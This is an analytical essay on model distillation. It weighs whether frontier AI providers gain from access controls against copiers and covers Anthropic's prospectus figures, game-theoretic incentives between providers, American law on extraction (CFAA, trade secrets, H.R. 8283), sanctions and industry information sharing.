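Something like this may have happened in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter, slow by its recent standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, mentions several possible reasons, none of them copying: customers disliked some of the Opus models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and Fable had problems over data retention. Anthropic stores Fable customers' prompts for 30 days, mainly for reasons other than preventing copying, but the complaints suggest that controls can lose a provider some business.

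Copying could also hurt a provider by helping a competitor sell a slightly worse but much cheaper model. The provider might then have to charge less, so m would fall even if its lead lasted just as long. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that new model pricing and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition from OpenAI could explain that drop as easily as competition from cheap Chinese models.

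### How much copying helps the copier

The value of access controls therefore depends mostly on how much sooner copying lets competitors catch up. Anthropic said in February that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, but it didn't specify either fraction.

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and say it makes that development significantly faster and cheaper. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That's weak evidence, because buying a model's answers is cheap. At list prices, the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February might have cost about $1.7 million, and a company training a competitive model could sensibly pay that for a small improvement.

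CNAS makes a similar argument, that the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. That is probably right, but they cost so little that saving even a week could justify them. CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that copying is widespread. It adds that China's industry for expert-written training data is fairly undeveloped, so Chinese developers may be getting such data from American models. This is decent evidence that copying is common, but it doesn't show how far behind these companies would be without it.

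Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A developer that hasn't yet built its own way to train a skill can make massive gains by distilling from the best model at it. In February, he considered Claude an especially valuable model to distil from for agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. He expected that advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up. He wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learnt from a large body of text. He also doubts that its effect would be easy to measure in months.

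Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would have a negligible effect on its next big model. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and that much data could meaningfully improve a model.

A third of Lambert's estimate of the extracted total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens. That is 8 to 21 times the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which the research organisation Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS overstates the difference when it claims that even a third would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude". The companies also didn't take equal shares. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek's exchanges would come to between 1.5 billion and 3.75 billion tokens, less than the R1 set.

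Sokhansanj's main reason for doubt is also DeepSeek, which had the fewest recorded exchanges of the three companies even though its models are among China's most powerful. The point was reasonable when he made it in July 2026, but Anthropic has since reported over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of that month. The earlier count also covered only Claude, while the security agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling GPT, Gemini and Grok models too. Part of his argument still holds, because DeepSeek was already famous for R1 in January 2025, and whatever it took from Claude in 2026 can't explain that.

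### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American policymakers partly because it seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, according to Just Security. The NSA, CISA and FBI give the figure as $5.6 million and trace it to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which R1 is based. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

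A company couldn't reproduce DeepSeek's work from nothing for $5.6 million. According to DeepSeek's own report, that figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier experiments. This research is a bigger omission than the purchase price of copied data, which explains very little of the difference. At Claude Opus 5.5's list price for output, 6.4 billion tokens would cost $128,000, and ten times as many would cost about $1.3 million.

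The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what American companies spent on developing models that could write such good data. A copier avoids some of that research. The saving could be large, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large it is or how much of the research DeepSeek did itself.

### Turning a better score into months

The obvious test of how much copied data helps would be to train the same model twice under identical conditions, with and without that data. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they don't have the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data or the distilled data. Even if they did, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

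Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter either. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Copying might explain this, since programming skills may be easier to extract. But a Chinese developer with limited resources might also have concentrated on skills customers pay for.

Smaller experiments do show that distillation works. CNAS reports that Epoch AI's limited measurements of publicly available distilled models showed meaningful improvements on particular benchmarks. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics, and these also improved by imitating a teacher model.

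A provider needs to know the effect in months, which requires another step:

months saved = points gained from copied data ÷ points the developer normally gains per month

If, in a hypothetical case, a developer improves by two points a month on some test and the copied data adds three points, copying has saved six weeks. That estimate applies only to the skill being tested, and only if the developer had no other good source of data. A copier might save six weeks on programming and no time on legal analysis, in which case the provider would lose its lead with only some customers.

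### The seven-month gap

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this lag is a rough guide to how long customers must wait for a comparable model they can download. It is only rough because some Chinese models are closed and some open ones come from other countries.

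The gap already reflects any copying that has taken place. Without copying, the average gap might have been eight months or 12, which would have very different implications for a provider. Copying alone can't close the gap completely, because a copier has to wait for a model's release, collect answers and train on them. Chips also affect the gap. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%.

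An average since 2023 also doesn't show how the gap changed over time. The security agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024. If the gap had narrowed sharply after that, copying would be one plausible reason, although Chinese developers also got better at reinforcement learning in the same period.

Better evidence may emerge over the next several months. Anthropic believes its new defences have sharply reduced what copiers can collect. If distillation is the core of these companies' development, those that relied on Claude should fall further behind. If they don't, Lambert's view will look more convincing. The test is far from perfect, because copiers can switch to another provider and may still have plenty of old data.

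For now, I would be suspicious of anyone who claimed to know whether copying saves a whole model two weeks or three months.

Controls that cost the example provider 1% or 2% of its margin would be worthwhile whether copying saves three months or two weeks, provided they stopped most of the copying. Controls that cost it 15% would have to extend a four-month lead by about 25 days to be worthwhile, which is possible only if copying saves three months.

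### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, is the best public evidence of what a leading provider earns and spends. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so there is no similar document for comparison.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion over the same period. That spending covers both training models and running them for customers, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on training.

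No provider appears to have published a budget for access control. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but there is no public count of how many work on preventing model copying or have moved to that work from training.

The example's $500 million monthly margin is at least plausible. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $620 million a month. The two measures differ, though, because Anthropic's margin is what remains after training costs and includes profit the company would still make if it fell behind.

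A $50 million budget for controls is about one day of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so it could pay for the controls without cancelling any training. However, chips and skilled engineers are scarcer than money. If classifiers had used 1% of the computing budget in the first half of 2026, they would have cost about $90 million, and the chips running them couldn't have trained or run anything else.

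These accounts give no evidence that copying has made Anthropic cut back on training. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Anthropic has also strengthened its access controls and turned away traffic that was probably worth tens of millions of dollars. If a month of lead is worth $500 million, a few extra days would repay that, so its behaviour doesn't prove that it thinks copying is very damaging.

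According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that copying its models through distillation could make them less distinctive and let competitors launch products at lower cost. But Mint counts 88 risk factors in the document, and companies have good legal reasons to mention nearly everything that might go wrong.

### Models held back for other reasons

If a provider thought copying was ruinous, it might delay a model or refuse to sell it. No provider is known to have delayed or withheld a whole model because of copying.

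The nearest example of a company withholding models to prevent copying is OpenAI's decision to keep new models from Cursor, which it justified partly by xAI's record of distillation. The decision affected one customer, and OpenAI later reversed it. Other suspensions and delays seem less closely related to copying. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but Zhou reports that the Commerce Department had imposed export restrictions on both models, and that Anthropic restored access after the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express, which doesn't connect the delay with copying. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities.

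In the model, delaying a release is unattractive partly because each month that the example provider holds back a finished AI model could cost it $500 million, ten times the price of the controls. Its American rivals would keep working during that month, so it might never regain the lost part of its lead.

### Releasing the next model sooner

A provider can try to keep its lead by always releasing a better model before copiers match its last one, instead of restricting their access.

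Suppose the example provider releases a model every five months, copiers catch up after four, and each training run costs $1 billion. The $1 billion figure is higher than today's typical cost, but CNAS cites an Epoch AI projection that the largest runs will exceed it by 2027. The provider could shorten its release cycle to four months, or keep the five-month cycle and spend $50 million per model on controls that preserve its lead for all five months.

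| Strategy | Average monthly profit |
|---|---|
| Release every five months, no controls | $200 million |
| Release every four months, no controls | $250 million |
| Release every five months, with controls that lose no customers | $290 million |
| Release every five months, with controls that lose 8% of the margin | $250 million |
| Release every five months, with controls that lose 15% of the margin | $215 million |

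In this example, guarding access pays better than more frequent training if it costs less than 8% of the margin. The comparison somewhat understates the value of training, because customers like better models whether or not anyone is copying the old ones, and faster releases also help against rivals that don't copy. But a company can't always get a worthwhile improvement in four months, and copiers also benefit from each new release, as MiniMax did when it quickly switched to a new Claude model.

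### Products that are harder to copy

Someone who copies a model by training on its answers doesn't get the provider's customers, its sales contracts or the software around the model. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note from the investment data company PitchBook, argues that benchmark leads fade in six to 12 months, while product integration and switching costs last longer. A company that has connected Claude to its code, documents and security systems won't leave as soon as a cheaper model matches Claude's benchmark scores.

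The simple model leaves this out because it assumes that the provider earns nothing once its lead ends. Suppose instead that loyal customers still bring in $300 million a month after the lead ends. Over a year, a four-month lead is worth $4.4 billion and a five-month lead $4.6 billion. Controls costing $50 million would pay only if they reduced the margin by less than about 3%, compared with 18% in the simple model. A provider with good products loses less from copying, so it has less reason to annoy its customers with checks.

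The Indian Express reports that for every $100 a group of Anthropic's customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. Demand for AI grew enormously over that year, so the increase doesn't prove that customers are locked in. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies also sell other developers' models, which probably makes switching easier.

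### Keeping the best model in-house

Lambert suggests that if distillation became an extreme risk, providers would offer their models only inside their own products. This would be very expensive for Anthropic, which, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by use. If closing the API cost the example provider half its margin, the provider would have to double its lead from four months to eight to break even. The loss might be smaller because some API customers would switch to the provider's own products. But copiers could switch too, and they already buy subscriptions in bulk.

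A provider can also keep its strongest model for internal use and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs. Lambert says leading developers already use internal-only models to generate training data. He recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Copiers could then train only on the smaller model's outputs. But a rival that sells its best model could win the customers who want the most capable one.

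An unsold model can still be useful to its owner. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Mint, and Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as putting AI that helps build better AI at the core of its business plan. If that plan works, a provider would lose less by keeping a new model to itself for a few months, because the model would speed up work on the next one.

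## Law, and the problem of the least guarded provider

A provider that tightens its checks may only send copiers to a competitor. Copiers can switch routes automatically, and one that can't get Claude's answers can often use GPT's instead. The provider then loses some honest customers, perhaps to the same competitor, and the copying continues. According to Just Security, OpenAI has suggested that the government could help by sharing intelligence and developing best practices. Such measures could cover the whole industry, which no single provider can do.

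### Why each provider may wait for the other

Suppose that two providers, A and B, sell equally good models and each chooses between lax and strict checks. The figures are invented:

- Copying costs each provider $30 million a month as long as either has lax checks, because a copier needs only one of them. If both are strict, it costs each $5 million.
- Strict checks cost $5 million a month to run.
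- If only one provider is strict, customers worth $25 million a month in profit move from it to the other.

The table shows the monthly effect on each provider's profit, in millions of dollars.

| | B is lax | B is strict |
|---|---|---|
| A is lax | A −30, B −30 | A −5, B −60 |
| A is strict | A −60, B −5 | A −10, B −10 |

A loses less by being lax, whatever B does. It loses $30 million instead of $60 million if B is lax, and $5 million instead of $10 million if B is strict. B faces the same choice, so both stay lax and lose $30 million each, although they would lose only $10 million each if both were strict.

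The result depends on how much business would switch. If it were worth only $15 million, a lax provider facing a strict one would lose $15 million, which is worse than the $10 million it would lose by being strict too. Each would then tighten its controls if it trusted the other to do the same, but neither would want to go first.

In general, a provider gains by tightening if

r > k + s

where r is the reduction in its own losses from copying, k the cost of running the checks and s the profit it loses when customers switch. In the example, r is zero for a provider that tightens alone, because the copiers simply move to the other one.

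A provider might still tighten alone if its model were clearly the best. Copiers who moved elsewhere would get poorer training data, and fewer customers would want to leave. If r were $20 million and s only $8 million, tightening alone would add $7 million a month. This may partly explain why Anthropic, whose Claude models were especially attractive to copiers, has been willing to restrict access. But Anthropic also paused its plan to charge subscribers more for automated use when a price cut by OpenAI seemed possible, so the problem still affects it.

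Aggregators are harder to persuade, since their r is close to zero, but CNAS points out that they depend on continued access to American models. Developers could therefore make better checks a condition of supply, though an aggregator could play developers off against each other unless they all required the same checks.

### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

Providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models, so a provider can sue for breach of contract if a customer does. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, calls contract the most direct legal tool available today. But a contract binds only the customer who accepted the terms. A company that trains on transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may not have broken any contract by buying them.

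Copyright offers providers very little protection. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Sokhansanj notes that the law can protect AI-generated text if a person has contributed enough to it. But that person would usually be the customer who wrote and edited the material, not the provider.

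In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California found that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, although keeping a permanent library of pirated ones wasn't. A copier could try the same fair use argument against Anthropic. Sokhansanj also thinks patents are a poor fit, because imitating a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights may well qualify, but the copier never sees them, and anyone with an account can get the model's answers. The most helpful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a competitor's public website. The appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote,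 and that using a bot to collect more quotes than any person could was potentially improper. In 2024 the court confirmed that the scraping had been improper.

Tiwari thinks this reasoning could extend to distillation, though imperfectly. Sokhansanj is more doubtful, because the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software code. I find his doubts persuasive for ordinary answers. Compulife's website was meant for people looking up a few quotes, whereas an API is meant for software that sends requests in bulk, so a provider can't easily argue that using a bot was improper in itself.

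Providers could have a much stronger trade secret claim over hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the legal position would differ if copiers could obtain full private reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have since described campaigns to obtain them. Providers encrypt the chains and refuse requests for them, which looks like a reasonable effort to keep them secret. A provider would still have to show that a particular copier had obtained the reasoning.

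### Why returning after a ban is different

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to see. Someone who opens an account under their real name, pays for it and trains a rival model on the answers probably hasn't broken this law, though they have broken the provider's terms.

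The reason is the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held that the law is about whether people may access the information, not why they want it. A paying customer may access a model's answers, even if the provider would object to how the customer later uses them.

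A ban changes this, because the provider has withdrawn its permission. If the operator returns under a false name, the provider can argue that the access itself was unauthorised, whatever its purpose. Sokhansanj therefore considers the CFAA more promising than trade secret law, at least against copiers who use false accounts or proxies to get round a ban.

This claim is also easier to prove because the ban and the new account are both in the provider's records, while training takes place on the copier's computers, where the provider can't see it. The provider still has to show that the same people are behind both accounts, so the evidence it uses to link accounts could be as useful in court as it is for detection.

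Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of defendants who used other people's credentials to get past the login on a public state website and extract protected records. The closest equivalent is copying a model through a stolen API key. Opening an account under an invented name is a little different, since the copier isn't using anyone else's credentials. The case against that copier would depend more on an earlier ban or on the provider's refusal to sell in the copier's country.

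Using false accounts may break other laws. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that payments connected with these offences could count as money laundering. Prosecutors could therefore have a case against resellers, even if the resellers never train a model.

The harder problem is reaching the people responsible. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Just Security warns that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against anyone in China. Resellers there seem to treat bans as a normal business expense. According to CNAS, one large reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs.

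### Whether answers should be property

Under existing law, a copier who pays, uses a real name and stays within the usage limits has at most breached a contract, and a copier who buys transcripts may not have breached one. Tiwari wants Congress to fill this gap with a narrow rule about the method and scale of extraction.

Just Security argues that technical defences can't change the incentives of copiers, who expect large benefits and almost no legal or commercial consequences. It also quotes Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who told Congress in May 2025 that it should develop laws "to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service".

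Sokhansanj opposes giving developers property rights in their models' answers. His main arguments are about control and competition:

- Developers would control what people do with text that the developers didn't write.
- If every breach of a company's terms counted as theft, the idea of theft would have no clear limit.
- Developers have themselves learnt from published research, open-source software and the public's writing. Letting them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate power in a few companies.

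He also worries that if the government treated distillation as trade secret theft in espionage cases, private companies might later use the same theory against ordinary competitors.

Jensen's proposal seems especially risky because a company could in effect write part of the criminal law by changing its terms of service. A small developer of open models could commit a crime by training on a few thousand answers, and so could a company that did what Elon Musk admitted xAI had done.

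Stronger protection is also meant to give companies a reason to keep paying for training, but Anthropic's accounts show no sign that copying has reduced its investment. Most of the campaigns that providers have described relied on false accounts or stolen keys, which a law against evading access controls can cover without making answers into property. The main exception is bought transcripts. Congress could make it unlawful to buy transcripts that the buyer knows the seller collected through fraudulent accounts. That would miss transcripts collected by legitimate applications, but I think this gap is acceptable because it leaves ordinary users free to do what they like with the answers they paid for.

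### The White House memorandum and the House bill

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes two steps the American government took in April 2026. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill against model extraction. The next day the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, about foreign distillation campaigns. In it, the White House promised to share information with American AI companies and previewed steps to hold foreign copiers accountable, according to CNAS, but the memorandum didn't make distillation a crime.

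The bill, H.R. 8283, is officially named the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April, and the committee approved it unanimously a week later. The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283* lists 21 cosponsors, 19 of them Republicans.

As introduced, the bill would work like this:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department would assess which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the fraudulent accounts for them.
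2. It would publish the names of those that had carried out or directed attacks within the past year on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
3. A government committee would vote on whether to add entities identified in later assessments to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies.
4. The president could freeze the property of identified entities within American reach.

The definition of an attack is broad enough to include getting round access controls, using false credentials, or simply breaking terms of service that forbid training on a model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose of requests from their volume and coordination, or from how their timing matched the development of another model.

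The bill applies only to foreigners, and any foreign company that carries out such an attack on an American model counts as an "entity of concern", not just those from China or Russia. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers under its own name could therefore end up on the public list. The bill exempts training that the model's owner has permitted. The part that creates the list includes no procedure for challenging an entry, which is a serious omission because a listing could lead to sanctions.

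Huizenga offered the measure again in June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), this time with the Commerce Department instead of the State Department in charge of the assessment and the list. It still wasn't law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

Congress may be more willing to pass controls on chips than on distillation. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. The distillation bill wasn't one of the three.

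A separate proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that two members introduced it on 22 October and that it went to a House committee.

Unfinished bills in the current Congress will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI safety and security laws, but says divided government makes the timing of those laws uncertain.

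### Customer checks and sanctions

General know-your-customer duties have made little progress. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but the proposal mainly covered rented computing, not questions put to a model. CNAS wants more limited measures. It asks the government to publish guidance on verifying business customers, and to put foreign aggregators on the Entity List if they have inadequate customer checks and copiers have used them.

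Placing a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List may not stop it from buying a model's answers. CNAS explains that the department doesn't currently treat cloud computing or API queries as items under its export rules. An American provider could therefore still legally answer a listed company's prompts, though the company might find it harder to buy chips. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Anthropic says Zhipu was still copying Claude in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's own rules already barred Zhipu from using Claude, so another formal ban might not have made much difference.

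CNAS wants Congress to close the legal gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access through cloud services and APIs. A narrower rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, it covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule restricts access to the computers a copier needs for training but doesn't restrict the purchase of training data.

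The rule will also make it harder to tell how well the providers' own defences are working, because if Chinese developers now fall further behind, the cause could be a shortage of copied data, a shortage of chips or both. Feng reports that Zhipu's next flagship model has missed its expected November release.

Just Security proposes sanctions in phases. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then use emergency economic powers to bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and to sanction individual researchers and resellers. If the copying continued, it would freeze the developers' assets and block their dealings with Americans. Each step would include conditions for lifting the sanctions, to give the developers a reason to stop.

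Sanctions could do more than bans because they threaten a company's other business. But a sanctioned company can set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States would find hard to replace. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may be better at punishing distillation than stopping it. They could also hurt American companies that build on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

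### Sharing information without breaking antitrust law

If providers share technical signs of copying, a network that one of them has found can't simply move to another. Sharing also helps with the incentive problem. A provider that can recognise a known reseller's payment cards doesn't need to ask every customer for a passport, so fewer honest customers have a reason to switch.

The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members exchange such information. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious prompts or account details. Companies could find matches without sharing the underlying text. Social media companies have used a similar system to identify terrorist material. The database's coverage would depend on which companies joined, and CNAS noted in June 2026 that xAI wasn't a member of the forum. CNAS also proposes inviting aggregators such as OpenRouter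 to take part.

Antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. Sharing the network address of a reseller is fairly safe. An agreement that every provider will demand the same documents, or refuse the same customer, is riskier because it could look like competitors dividing up or excluding buyers. But an agreement to adopt equally strict checks would also most directly solve the problem in the payoff table. A law that required the checks would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies wouldn't have made an agreement with each other.

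American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share properly limited information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 turned this into an exemption from antitrust law. CNAS says that distillation doesn't fit neatly into the exemption, because people who copy models abuse a commercial service and don't usually break into a network or use malware. CNAS therefore asks the agencies for guidance specifically on distillation.

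The exemption may have lapsed. Sokhansanj reported in July that Congress had extended it to 30 September 2026 while considering a longer renewal, and it isn't clear whether Congress has renewed it since. Some sharing would still be legal after a lapse, because the reasoning of the 2014 statement would still apply. But a statement by the agencies doesn't protect a company from private lawsuits the way an exemption can, and cautious lawyers would probably slow the sharing down.

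The Stored Communications Act is another difficulty because it restricts when providers may disclose their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, but CNAS says it is unsettled how that exception applies to sharing across the industry. H.R. 8283 would set up a confidential channel for companies to report attacks to the Commerce Department, which is not the same as letting them warn each other directly.

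### What common rules could cost

A shared blacklist would make wrongful bans much more serious. A developer wrongly banned by OpenAI can now go to Anthropic or Google, but a common list could shut them out of all three. CNAS would not have providers share personal information about legitimate users, but that doesn't help a developer wrongly identified as a copier, because the provider no longer regards them as legitimate.

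Providers could reduce this risk by investigating matches instead of banning people on a match alone. Entries should expire, and the company that added one should have to correct it everywhere if an appeal succeeds. Some secrecy is reasonable, since copiers would like to know which of their cards are on the list, but providers can tell a person that they have been listed without showing them all the evidence.

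Uniform checks would also favour large providers. If a verification and monitoring system cost $5 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with a few hours' revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of its revenue on it. The start-up might also have been winning customers because it was easier to join. A legal duty could apply only to the models that copiers most want, but a provider would then have to start complying just as its model began to compete with the leaders'.

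Open-weight models would remain available without any check. A developer that can't copy Claude can download a Chinese model whose maker may have trained it partly on Claude's answers, and train on that model's answers instead. CNAS warns that one successful copier can pass its gains on to many others this way. So even perfect cooperation among American providers would only delay the spread of capabilities, roughly until a comparable open model appeared.
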